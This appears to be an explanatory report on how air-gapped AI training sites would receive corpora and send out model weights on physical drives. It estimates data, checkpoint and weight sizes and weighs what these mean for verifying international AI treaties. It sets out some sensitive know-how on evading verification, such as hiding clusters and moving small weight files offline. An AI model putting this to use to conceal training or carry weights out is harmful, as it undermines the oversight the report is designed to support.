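# Moving AI training data and model weights by physical shipment instead of networks

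## What an air-gapped training site takes in and sends out

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by repeatedly adding a likely next piece. Chat assistants and coding agents are built on such programs. The program's output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Together, the parameter values are called the model's weights. Anyone with a model's weights and suitable chips can run it anywhere.

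Companies train AI models in data centers full of specialized chips. Such a data center normally has at least one wide-area link, which is a network connection that leaves the site, such as leased fiber, an internet line or a satellite channel. An air-gapped site has no network connection between its computers and the outside world. According to the software vendor Shakudo, NIST, the US standards agency, notes in its glossary that data can still cross an air gap, but only manually. Somebody copies files onto a drive, carries the drive across and copies the files off again.

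Typical air-gapped networks include military and government networks that handle classified information, according to the software company SUSE. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado, a supercomputer on its classified network, was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model. An OpenAI representative had brought the weights to the laboratory that May in locked metal briefcases, with an armed escort, Keating (2026) reported for Vox in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. *Security Architecture*, part of a proposed security standard for AI developers known as SL5, would also put the development of advanced models behind an air gap. It allows only a narrow outlet from the enclaves that hold the weights, and any transfer too large for that outlet would go on encrypted physical media. The lack of an outside connection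 at an AI data center is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a violation.

But Los Alamos received a finished model. Training one is a much larger job, and what has to cross the site's boundary depends on how the training goes.

### How developers make a model

In the first stage, pretraining, developers assemble a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text, images and other data. Software splits the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones and average about four bytes each in English. The model's parameters start as random numbers. The model processes a batch of text from the corpus, predicting the next token at each position. The training program measures the error in those predictions, calculates a small change to each parameter that would have reduced it, applies the changes, and moves on to the next batch. A large run takes weeks or months on thousands of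 chips, which exchange the changes they calculate, called gradients, over the site's internal network.

The training loop uses stored text and electricity, and no step requires an outside connection. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how states might enforce AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note that the traffic that distinguishes a training cluster runs between its own machines, where an outsider cannot see it.

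Because chips and cables fail, the training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of everything it would need to resume. A checkpoint holds the weights and the optimizer state, which is a set of numbers the training algorithm keeps for each parameter to decide how far to move it next. After a breakdown, the engineers reload the latest checkpoint and lose only the work done since. The finished model doesn't need the optimizer state, so the final weights take up much less space than a checkpoint.

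Pretraining produces a model that is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions. To correct this, developers post-train the model on worked examples of the answers they want, then have it attempt problems, often in mathematics or programming. Software or human graders score the attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to favor whatever scored well. The examples and problems amount to far less data than the pretraining corpus, but developers revise them far more often as they find out what the model does badly. Running the model afterwards to answer questions or do work is called inference, and it can happen at the training site or elsewhere.

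### What crosses the boundary, and how often

Take a site that pretrains and post-trains one model and then hands it over for others to run. Apart from people, electricity and cooling water, these are its flows:

| Direction | What crosses | How often |
|---|---|---|
| In | Pretraining corpus | Once per model, in one load or several |
| In | Software and updates | A large first load, then small updates |
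| In | Post-training material | In batches, as developers revise it |
| In | Spare parts | Throughout |
| Out | Final weights | Once per finished version |
| Out | Checkpoints | Seldom; most never leave |
| Out | Logs and test results | Throughout, if anyone outside needs them |
| Out | Failed drives and other broken parts | Throughout |

The corpus is the largest thing the site takes in. It doesn't all have to be there on the first day, since a training run takes weeks to get through it, but developers settle most of its contents in advance. A site that only post-trains an existing model takes in that model's weights instead of a corpus. The software that comes in is more varied. Sonatype's *An Air Gap Doesn’t Remove the Supply Chain* lists what now crosses into isolated government networks: source code, language packages, container images (programs bundled with everything they need to run)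 and, increasingly, model weights.

Only the final weights have to leave the site, because without them the outside world gets nothing except what the site's own chips produce by running the model. Checkpoints need to leave only if another site will continue the training or if someone wants an off-site backup in case of fire. Engineers at the site can read the logs there, so logs need to leave only when the person who understands the problem is somewhere else.

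The need for spare parts is easy to overlook, but it is the most persistent one in the table. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide a training cluster on the seabed, and finds that maintenance is the worst obstacle. Its evidence is Meta's training run for the largest Llama 3 model, which used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop roughly every half hour. Not every stop needs a new part. Often a technician has to unplug an optical transceiver (the plug that turns electrical signals into light) and push it back in, or clean dust off a fiber. But somebody has to be there, and some components do need replacing.

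Every large data center, networked or not, receives such hardware by road or air. An air gap therefore adds drives carrying data to the crates and technicians that already come and go.

The corpus and the final weights make up most of the data, and each crosses the air gap once, at a time the developers can plan for. Recurring transfers are mostly small, except when several sites train a single model together. Those sites must frequently exchange large amounts of data, in the form of gradients or a condensed version of them. *Security Architecture* treats it as an open question whether such training could work across an air gap at all, and gives a speculative example in which sites exchange gradients once a day on physical media.

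### Why a verifier would care

Several groups have proposed international agreements that would limit the training of the most capable models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is among the strictest. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's table of its terms, it would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, require monitoring of runs above 10^22, and set the threshold for monitored hardware at the equivalent of 16 H100 chips. Rules like these need a verifier, the state or body that checks whether a party complies.

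The shipments that matter to a verifier depend on what the rule forbids. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concentrate on pretraining, which tends to use the most chips and so is the easiest stage to watch, though they acknowledge that the size of a pretraining run is a poor measure of danger. If the rule limits pretraining, an incoming corpus is a sign that a run may be about to start. If the danger comes from using an existing model, the verifier has to know about every copy in operation. For this case, Scher and Thiergart suggest confining the weights to a few closely watched data centers, which fails if even one drive carries the weights out.

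Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, distinguish cooperative verification, such as inspections, from unilateral verification, which uses satellites and espionage without the other side's cooperation. Both might make use of a site's wide-area link. Inspectors could attach monitoring devices to the link at a declared site, a data center that its owner has reported to the verifier. An intelligence service looking for a secret, undeclared site might notice the traffic on its link.

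The fullest account of how these tasks fit together is that of Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. In their scheme the owners of large AI clusters declare, confidentially, what chips they have and what they do with them. The verifier then has to establish that the declared work complies with the rules and that there is no undeclared work. Each of these splits in two, which gives four questions:

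- Did the chips really do the work that the owner declared? (Subgoal 1.A)
- Does that work satisfy the rules? (Subgoal 1.B)
- Did the chips in known data centers also do something large that the owner left out? (Subgoal 2.A)
- Does anyone have a hidden data center, or a large scattered collection of chips? (Subgoal 2.B)

If the answers are all satisfactory, then all large-scale use of AI chips complies with the rules. But a party that means to cheat needs only one gap and will pick the one where it is least likely to be caught, so Baker and colleagues think the whole regime is about as strong as its weakest check.

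At a declared site, moving data on drives mainly affects Subgoal 2.A of this scheme. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose recording a fingerprint of everything that passes through the site's external connections, so that the results of undeclared work cannot leave unnoticed over the network. They assume that someone else monitors what is physically carried in and out, and they do not cover undeclared sites. For undeclared sites, which fall under Subgoal 2.B, the difficulty is that a site with no network connection produces no traffic to monitor.

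A training site's outside traffic consists of downloaded datasets, library updates and uploaded checkpoints. An air gap removes it entirely, but if Koopmanschap and Barten are right, that is a small loss for anyone looking for hidden data centers. They judge the traffic modest, intermittent and at best a weak signal even before anybody tries to suppress it, so no serious detection plan could have relied on it heavily.

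### Counting chips instead of searching for buildings

Baker and colleagues build their scheme on chips, although a verifier could in principle track electricity, or data and algorithms, instead. They chose chips because electricity has countless other uses and stored data takes up very little room compared with the machines that process it. Harack and colleagues also find chips easier to control than data or algorithms. Both groups therefore regard what an air-gapped site receives on drives as the wrong thing to count.

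Scher and Thiergart argue that a verifier should track chips from the factory onward instead of relying on finding secret data centers. The first of their three reasons is that the data centers of concern may be small. Methods for training one model across distant sites keep improving, and a run that needs 100,000 H100s might be spread over 20 sites with 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as roughly 5,500 American homes, and the world already had around 500 data centers of more than 10 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart think a state could hide a cluster of that size without much difficulty.

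Their second reason is that an AI agreement is about chips. When they wrote, most data centers did work other than AI, which accounted for less than a fifth of the industry's electricity in 2024, though that share has surely grown. A government might well refuse to let foreign inspectors into the data centers that run its classified networks. Finally, the supply chain is narrow. Fewer than 20 fabrication plants matter for AI chips, so production is far easier to watch than every large building in a country.

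The first of these arguments weakens somewhat when the hidden sites are air-gapped. Twenty sites can train one model only if they keep exchanging gradients, the only flow that is both large and frequent. A state that wants small sites therefore needs network links between them, or a courier service on a scale nobody has demonstrated. Avoiding links pushes it back toward a single large site, which is easier to find. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can still pick out most facilities of 10,000 or more H100s if the owner doesn't try to conceal them. If the owner does try, they would not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

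Chip tracking does not remove the need to search for buildings either, because it begins late. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but had identified the facilities housing only 15 percent. Much of the remainder is probably traceable with more work. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect about a million chips to stay unaccounted for, and those are the ones a secret site would use. Scher and Thiergart want both kinds of monitoring but trust chip tracking more.

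So a verifier would still have to search for sites, and an air-gapped one raises two questions. The first is whether drives can bring in the corpus and everything sent after it, and take out the weights, fast enough for the work to go on without a network link. The second is what evidence the shipments leave, in courier and customs records or at the site's entrances, that a verifier could find.

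## How large a pretraining corpus is

Developers state the size of a pretraining corpus in tokens, but drives hold bytes. The conversion is one multiplication:

size = tokens × bytes per token

Many developers publish the number of tokens in their pretraining corpora. The number of bytes per token depends on the form in which the text is moved. Raw web pages take up hundreds of times more space than the training text developers make from them.

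### From web pages to training text

Much of a typical corpus starts out as web pages. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has been copying parts of the web since 2007, releases a free archive roughly every month. It reports that the January 2026 archive contains 2.3 billion pages and is 398 tebibytes (TiB) uncompressed. A tebibyte is about 1.1 terabytes (TB), so that is 438 TB. The October archive is 371 TiB.

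Web pages consist largely of layout code, scripts and links rather than prose, and these are repetitive, so they compress well. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 360 TiB of uncompressed content, which takes up 85 TiB when compressed. A text-only version of the same pages takes up less than 6 TiB. Purdue University's computing center, RCAC, reports that its copy of the January archive's text files takes up 6.5 TB.

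Most of that text is still unfit for training, because it is full of advertisements, menus, keyword lists and copies of other pages. *FineWeb* describes how Hugging Face built a public dataset from 96 Common Crawl archives. The company's engineers extracted the text themselves because they found that Common Crawl's text-only files kept too much boilerplate. Basic filters left 36 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicate pages within each archive reduced that to 20 trillion, and further quality filters reduced it to 15 trillion. The resulting dataset takes up 44 TB, or about 2.9 bytes per token. That is less than the usual four bytes because the files are compressed, even though they also include metadata such as each page's address.

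For a single monthly archive, the stages look roughly like this:

| Form of the data | Size per archive |
|---|---|
| Web pages, uncompressed | 396 TB |
| Web pages, compressed | 93 TB |
| Extracted text, compressed | 6.4 TB |
| Filtered text, compressed | 0.46 TB |
| Filtered text as token IDs, two bytes each | 0.31 TB |

The top three rows of the table describe the August 2026 archive, and the bottom two are averages over FineWeb's 96 archives, so they don't cover the same pages. The orders of magnitude should still hold.

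Some sources quote a much smaller reduction, 67-fold, for cleaning web data. The figure comes from *WanJuan-CC* (Jin, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), which kept 1.48 percent of the documents in 90 Common Crawl archives. Of the original documents, 52.6 percent yielded English text. Rules against malformed text removed 38 percent of those, near-deduplication removed 90 percent of the remainder, safety filters removed 14 percent of what was left, and a final filter against advertising and bad writing removed about half of the rest.

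The 67-fold reduction is in the number of documents, and the reduction in bytes is much larger because the pages that are kept also lose most of their bytes when the layout code is removed. Dividing 398 TiB by 67 gives about 6 TiB, far too much for one cleaned archive. Jin and colleagues ended up with 1 trillion tokens in 4.45 TB. If their 90 archives held 200 to 400 TiB each, the usual range according to Hugging Face, the reduction in bytes was between 4,000-fold and 9,000-fold. For FineWeb it was between 500-fold and 1,000-fold.

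Much of the difference comes from how each team handled duplicates. Jin and colleagues removed pages that recurred from one archive to the next. Hugging Face tried that too and was left with only 4 trillion tokens, but models trained on a sample of them did hardly better than models trained on text with the duplicates left in, so it went back to removing duplicates within each archive separately. Two teams can start from nearly the same web pages and produce corpora that differ in size by a factor of 15, so a verifier cannot work out from the size of the web how much text a site should be receiving. A larger share of the text is lost for less common languages. *WanJuanSiLu* (2025) describes a pipeline that kept 0.4 percent of the original data.

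### Bytes per token

Before training, software called a tokenizer replaces each token with its token ID, a number that gives the token's position in a fixed vocabulary. A developer can ship the corpus as text and tokenize it at the training site, or tokenize it first and ship the IDs.

For text, the average of four bytes per token varies with the tokenizer and the material. The Korean company Motif Technologies compared several current tokenizers on the same samples in *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on its latest model. The tokenizer of DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese model, averaged 4.73 bytes per token on English Wikipedia, 4.20 on Chinese, 3.80 on program code and 3.34 on Korean. Four bytes is a reasonable estimate for mixed text, though a little low for English.

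Programs often store each token ID as a 32-bit number, which takes four bytes and saves no space over plain text. But an ID needs only enough bits to distinguish the vocabulary's entries, and *n* bits can distinguish 2^*n* entries. DeepSeek-V4's vocabulary has 129,280 entries, just under 2^17 (131,072), so 17 bits are enough. A vocabulary of 160,000 needs 18 bits, which can distinguish up to 262,144 entries.

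DeepSeek-V4 makes a good worked example because its corpus is among the largest that any developer has disclosed. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained the larger version, Pro, on 33 trillion tokens and the smaller one, Flash, on 32 trillion. For 33 trillion tokens the formula gives:

| Form of the data | Bytes per token | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | about 4 | 132 TB |
| 32-bit IDs | 4 | 132 TB |
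| IDs packed in 18 bits (160,000-entry vocabulary) | 2.25 | 74 TB |
| IDs packed in 17 bits (DeepSeek-V4's own vocabulary) | 2.125 | 70 TB |

The figure for plain text is the least certain of these. Based on Motif's measurements, 33 trillion tokens would take up 125 TB if they were all code and 156 TB if they were all English. The sizes for token IDs don't depend on the language, but a site that receives only IDs has to use the tokenizer that produced them unless it converts them back into text.

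All four sizes are also based on the assumption that every token is new. Developers count the tokens a model processes in training, and they often train on good material more than once. The corpus on the drives can therefore be smaller than the size calculated from that count.

### What current models use

Companies that release their model weights often publish a token count too. *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 15.5 trillion for a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (Pavlichenko, 2026) gives 10.6 trillion for a much smaller model from JetBrains, which makes programming tools. The makers of a Korean model cut a pool of 20 trillion tokens to 10 trillion before training on it, according to *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). Two of the projects release everything, including their data. Marin began its 18-trillion-token run in September, according to Open Athena's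 *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The other project is a family of six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, described in *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026).

| Model | Tokens (trillions) | Size at 4 bytes per token | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 | 132 TB | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 22 | 88 TB | *K2-Horizon* |
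| Marin 535B | 18 | 72 TB | Open Athena |
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 | 62 TB | *Kimi K2* |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 15.1 | 60 TB | *K2-Horizon* |
| Motif 3 | 12.5 | 50 TB | *Motif 3* |
| Mellum 2 | 10.6 | 42 TB | Pavlichenko |
| Solar Open 2 | 10 | 40 TB | *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* |

The leading closed models are missing because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose their token counts. Their corpora may well be larger than DeepSeek's, but even 100 trillion tokens would take up only 400 TB as plain text.

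The figure in the Motif 3 row is too low because its tokenizer can treat a common phrase such as "of the" as one token, so it averages 5.68 bytes per token on English. Motif estimates that its 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers it tested. Estimating the weight of drives from a declared token count therefore requires knowing the tokenizer too.

The university has published K2-Horizon's training data, so the formula can be checked against real files. The five pretraining datasets total 21.6 TB. The corpus has 22 trillion tokens, so the files come to about one byte per token, a quarter of what the formula predicts for plain text. Compression, repeated passes over the same text, and public datasets that the team used but did not need to republish could each explain part of the gap. The 88 TB that the formula predicts looks like a ceiling for that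 corpus, and the drives that carried it might have held far less.

The size of a corpus is also a poor guide to how much computation a training run uses. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. The K2 Team trained a model of 3.7 billion parameters and one of 32 billion on the same 22-trillion-token corpus. By that rule, the small model took about 5 × 10^23 operations and the large one about 4 × 10^24. The proposed superintelligence treaty sets a limit of 10^24, so the same box of drives could supply either a run that the treaty allows under monitoring or one about four times the limit.

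### Images, audio and video

All of this concerns text, but most leading models also learn from images. Many learn from audio and video too, which take up much more storage space.

In 2021, the German nonprofit LAION released LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million images with captions. With every image shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels, which is small by current standards, the collection occupies about 10 TB. Each image takes about 25 kilobytes, as much as a 4,000-word article. Five billion images of that size would fill about 125 TB, nearly as much as the whole text corpus of DeepSeek-V4.

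Video adds far more data to a corpus than audio does. An hour of speech compressed to 64 kilobits per second takes up 29 megabytes, so a million hours would add 29 TB. An hour of high-definition video at 5 megabits per second, an ordinary streaming rate, takes up 2.25 gigabytes, so a million hours would add 2,250 TB, or 2.25 petabytes (PB). DeepSeek-V4's 132 TB of text takes up about as much space as 59,000 hours of this video.

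However, developers don't have to ship the video at full quality. If they kept one frame per second, at the size of LAION's images, an hour would shrink to 90 megabytes and a million hours to 90 TB. They would lose the sound and most of the motion, which may matter, depending on the model. Because its size depends on such choices, a multimodal corpus is much harder to estimate than a text corpus. A few petabytes would not be unusual, and the engineers who flew training data to Malaysia in 2025 carried about that much.

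### Making the shipment smaller

Filtering the data before shipping it reduces the volume most. FineWeb's 96 source archives would total between 21 and 42 PB uncompressed, while the finished dataset is 44 TB. The filtering can be done away from the training site. Hugging Face ran its filters on thousands of ordinary processor cores, which any large company or university can rent. A developer with an air-gapped site would have good reason to filter the data elsewhere, on networked computers, and send in only the result.

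Some developers may need to do little cleaning themselves. About 70 percent of Motif 3's corpus came from datasets that Nvidia had already filtered and released publicly. A verifier trying to detect a secret project while it gathers data would have to distinguish it from everyone else downloading the same files.

Stricter filtering makes the corpus smaller still. Hugging Face also released a 1.3-trillion-token subset of FineWeb that keeps only the most educational pages. At the full dataset's ratio of bytes to tokens, it would take up about 4 TB. Models trained on Hugging Face's educational selections beat those trained on any other open web dataset on several tests of knowledge and reasoning. However, those models were small, and developers of large models have continued to use ten trillion tokens or more.

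Compression reduces the corpus less than filtering does, but it takes almost no effort. Standard programs shrink English text to roughly a third of its size, which would bring 132 TB down to about 44 TB. That is smaller than the packed token IDs would be, and the site can still choose its own tokenizer.

Sending only the finished mixture makes it harder to change during training, as developers often do. Motif started its run with 19 datasets and ended with 57, adjusting the proportions throughout. The K2 Team trained its largest model in two phases, with a revised mixture for the second. An air-gapped site can also change its mixture if it holds surplus data to choose from or receives more partway through. The later deliveries need not be large. After the main pretraining, the K2 Team trained the same model on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, which would be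 less than 8 TB as text.

A site can also produce some of its own data by using an existing model to write synthetic data, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems or clearer versions of existing web pages. The K2 Team generated about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic data for pretraining. If an air-gapped site produced that much of a 22-trillion-token corpus itself, it would need to bring in about 48 TB of text instead of 88 TB. It would also need the weights of the generating model and any source text for that model to rewrite.

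Generating the data on site uses chips that could be training. A model needs about two operations per parameter to write a token, compared with six to train on one. If the model writing the data is as large as the one in training, each synthetic token therefore adds at least a third to the compute needed to train on it, and more if developers discard failed outputs. A smaller model would add less. On-site generation saves shipping only about 40 TB, which fits on a couple of large drives, and hardly anyone would use scarce AI chips to avoid carrying those. Developers who generate data at the training site will mostly do so because the chips are there.

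## How large checkpoints and final weights are

The finished model that leaves a training site takes up far less space than the corpus that went in, and its size follows from another multiplication:

size = parameters × bytes per parameter

A full training checkpoint typically takes up 10 to 14 bytes per parameter, while the final weights can take up little more than half a byte per parameter. For Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026, a full checkpoint would be 28 to 39 TB, and the final weights are about 1.56 TB.

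### Fourteen bytes per parameter

AI chips work fastest with short numbers, so developers run most training arithmetic on 16-bit copies of the weights. But a 16-bit number holds only about three significant digits, and a single training step often changes a weight by too little to register in them. If a weight is 1 and the step should add 0.0001, the 16-bit result rounds back to 1. Training programs therefore also keep a 32-bit master copy of every weight, which holds about seven digits. They add each change to the master copy, then round the result to get the next 16-bit working weights. Engineers call this mixed-precision training.

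The rest of a checkpoint comes from the training algorithm, or optimizer. The most common one, Adam, keeps two running averages for each parameter, known as moments. If *g* is the parameter's latest gradient, Adam updates the averages *m* and *v* like this:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

It then moves the weight by an amount proportional to *m*/√*v*. The first average smooths out differences between batches. The second tracks the gradients' usual size, so that parameters with small gradients still move at a reasonable pace. DeepSeek sets β₁ to 0.9 and β₂ to 0.95 where it uses a variant of Adam, so the averages cover roughly the last 10 and 20 steps.

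Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, add up what a full checkpoint has to hold:

| Stored for each parameter | Precision | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Working weight | 16-bit | 2 |
| Master copy | 32-bit | 4 |
| First moment | 32-bit | 4 |
| Second moment | 32-bit | 4 |
| Total | | 14 |

The table omits gradients because the program computes new ones from the next batch. The working weights are also redundant, since rounding the master copy reproduces them, so a developer short of space could store only 12 bytes per parameter.

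At 14 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI announced in 2020, would take up 2.45 TB. *BITSNAP* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives 2.3 TB. The 6 percent gap is probably a matter of units, because 2.45 TB is 2,282 gibibytes (GiB), the binary gigabytes that many programs report, and counting 1,000 of those as a terabyte gives 2.3. But Peng and colleagues seem to have calculated their figure rather than measured a file, so the agreement mostly shows that two research groups count the same bytes. The measured size of a checkpoint saved to disk is better evidence.

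### Why newer checkpoints are nearer ten

Feng and Bertoncini's company, Applied Compute, trains Kimi K3 further for particular tasks. Their *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (2026) reports that a full checkpoint of the model takes about 28 TB, or 10 bytes per parameter instead of 14. Applied Compute uses Adam but stores both moments as 16-bit numbers, which saves two bytes per parameter on each.

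Changing the optimizer can save the same amount. Muon, which several developers have adopted for large models, stores only a running total of past gradients, called momentum. Adam also stores a second moment, which it uses to scale each parameter's step separately. Muon instead uses the momentum alone, rescaling each matrix of it so that its effect is about equally strong in every direction. A checkpoint then needs two bytes per parameter for the working weight, four for the master copy and four for the momentum, or 10 in all, if the momentum is in 32-bit numbers.

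Both of the largest open models use Muon. In Moonshot's launch post, Kimi (2026) describes K3's optimizer as Per-Head Muon, which treats some parts of each matrix separately. The *DeepSeek-V4* report describes the algorithm, including its single buffer. DeepSeek uses the Adam variant for a few components, chiefly the two tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. With 129,280 tokens and 7,168 numbers per token, those tables hold about 1.9 billion parameters in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about 0.1% of the model's 1.6 trillion, so they hardly affect the total.

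A full checkpoint of Kimi K3 would take up 39 TB at 14 bytes per parameter, and one of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take up 22 TB. The developers' own runs probably use closer to 10 bytes per parameter, which would make the checkpoints 28 TB and 16 TB. Neither company has published the size of its checkpoints.

### Quantization

Dropping the optimizer state leaves two bytes per parameter, or 5.6 TB for Kimi K3. The files Moonshot released are less than a third of that. The launch post does not give their size, but *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) puts them at 1.56 TB, and a copy of the repository on Hugging Face is the same size.

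The difference is due to quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Kimi K3 uses a format called MXFP4. Four bits have only 16 possible patterns, which MXFP4 assigns to 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Weights are usually much smaller than these values, so each group of 32 weights shares a scale, a power of two that the chip multiplies each stored value by. If the scale is 1/128, a weight of 0.0130 is 1.66 times the scale. The nearest available value is 1.5, so the file records the weight as 1.5/128, or 0.0117. The scale takes eight bits, which adds a quarter of a bit to each of the 32 weights, for a total of 4.25 bits per weight.

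The released file averages about 4.5 bits per parameter (1.56 TB × 8 ÷ 2.8 trillion) because Moonshot did not quantize everything. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, with most of its parameters in small subnetworks called experts. Each of its layers has 896 experts, and a component called a router sends each token through 16 of them. According to the SGLang team, which makes a widely used program for running models, Moonshot put the experts in MXFP4 and kept the router, the attention mechanism and the shared experts, which process every token, at higher precision. SemiAnalysis describes a similar list of exceptions in the model's configuration file.

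The model's published dimensions are enough to calculate its file size. Each expert consists of three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or 33 million parameters in total. There are 896 experts in each of 92 layers, so the experts have 2.72 trillion parameters altogether. Feng and Bertoncini report that all other parameters are stored as 16-bit numbers. Their count of the parameters that process each token implies that there are about 55 billion of these other parameters.

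| Part of Kimi K3 | Parameters | Bits each | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 2.72 trillion | 4.25 | 1.45 TB |
| Everything else | 0.055 trillion | 16 | 0.11 TB |
| Total | 2.78 trillion | about 4.5 | 1.56 TB |

The total matches the download. About 2 percent of the parameters account for 7 percent of the file.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is smaller on both counts. Its files take up 865 GB, according to 4o4 AI's *deepseek v4 almost on the frontier a fraction of the price*, or 4.3 bits per parameter. The average is lower than Kimi K3's because DeepSeek stores most of the parameters outside the experts in eight bits, as the copy of the model card in Interfaze's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* shows. DeepSeek also released the base model, which had only been pretrained, and stored most of its parameters, including the experts, in eight bits. At one byte per parameter, it would take up about 1.6 TB. A site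 that sends out a pretrained model for others to post-train may therefore send about twice as much data as one that does the post-training itself.

| Model | Parameters | Checkpoint at 14 bytes | Checkpoint at 10 bytes | Released weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 39 TB | 28 TB | 1.56 TB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 22 TB | 16 TB | 0.87 TB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.28 trillion | 4.0 TB | 2.8 TB | 0.16 TB |

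Moonshot's earlier models show the saving more directly. The original Kimi K2 was a 1.03 TB download. Willison notes that Kimi K2 Thinking, which also has a trillion parameters but stores its weights in a four-bit format, was only 594 GB.

Rounding 0.0130 to 0.0117 is an error of 10 percent, and errors that large in trillions of weights could ruin a model. Developers avoid this by letting the model adapt to the rounding during post-training. In DeepSeek's version, the program rounds the 32-bit master copy of the weights to four bits before each step, computes with the rounded weights, and then applies the changes to the master copy. The model learns to give good answers with the weights it will have after release. Moonshot did the same for Kimi K3, starting with the first stage of post-training.

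The method seems to have little effect on a model's predictions. Feng and Bertoncini compared a 16-bit copy of Kimi K3 in their training software with two copies in the software that answers questions, one 16-bit and one four-bit. Both copies' predictions differed from the training copy's by about the same amount. They suspect that Kimi K3 is unusually tolerant of the method because more than half of the parameters that process any one token remain in 16 bits, compared with only about 3 percent in GLM 5.2, another open model.

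Quantization also reduces the hardware needed to use a model after it leaves the site. Feng and Bertoncini can run the four-bit version of Kimi K3 on one server of Nvidia B300 chips, although they get good performance from two servers. A 16-bit version would need four. Moonshot itself recommends 64 or more chips, but only for serving many customers efficiently.

Model weights are the most valuable thing an AI training site makes, and also one of the smallest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights take up about 1/150 of the space of its training corpus in plain text. A verifier who wanted to keep them from leaving the site by limiting outgoing data would have to set the limit below a terabyte, or below 200 GB for DeepSeek-V4-Flash's weights.

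### What the final weights leave out

Someone who has only the final weights cannot resume the training run exactly. They can't recover the 32-bit master copy from four-bit weights, because many different 32-bit values round to the same four-bit one. They also lack the optimizer's moments or momentum, the run's position in the corpus, and the state of its random number generators, though these last two take up almost no space.

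How much this matters depends on what the recipient wants to do. An engineer investigating why a run went wrong may need to reproduce it exactly, which requires a full checkpoint. Someone who just wants a better model can continue training with a new optimizer whose moments are reset to zero. Peng and colleagues warn that resuming from a heavily compressed checkpoint can make the model's error jump, and that the run may then need hundreds or thousands of steps to recover. In the worst case, training becomes unstable. But the usual setback would be a small part of a large run. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens in batches of up to 75.5 million, which takes at least 424,000 steps, so losing a thousand steps would waste about a quarter of a percent of the run.

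Applied Compute, which is separate from Moonshot, showed in practice that training can continue from released weights without the original optimizer state. It took Moonshot's released model, set up its own optimizer and trained all the model's parameters on a difficult programming task. After 50 steps, which took less than a day, the model had caught up with one about a tenth of its size that had been training for several days. A verifier should therefore not be much reassured that a site let out only final weights, because another site could train them further. Including the optimizer state would mainly have made the handover smoother.

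### How often a site writes checkpoints

Peng and colleagues report that training runs usually save a checkpoint every few hundred steps. Runs that fail more often need more frequent checkpoints. Meta's OPT, a model the size of GPT-3, failed about twice a day during training.

The best interval is a compromise. If each save holds up training for a time *C*, saving every *T* minutes wastes a fraction *C*/*T* of the run. If failures occur every *M* minutes on average, each one destroys about half an interval of work, which wastes a further *T*/2*M*. The sum is smallest when

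T = √(2CM)

If a training run fails every three hours, as Meta's Llama 3 run did, and each save delays training by one minute, the best interval between saves is about 19 minutes. If engineers cut the delay to 10 seconds, the best interval drops to about eight minutes.

Kimi K3's 28 TB checkpoint took 75 to 90 minutes to save because the shared storage that Feng and Bertoncini used could write only 5 to 6 gigabytes per second. They made the writes two to four times faster by skipping a cache in the operating system, but even then a site that stopped training during every save would lose much of its time. Most large sites therefore copy the training state into ordinary memory, which takes seconds, and let training continue while other processors write the copy to disk.

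Han and colleagues take this further by matching each copy to the kind of failure it guards against. After a software crash, the machine's memory still holds the latest state. If the machine breaks, a neighboring one has a duplicate. The program needs the copy in permanent storage only when a whole rack loses power, which is rare. Between full checkpoints, the system saves only the changes since the last one and replays them after a failure.

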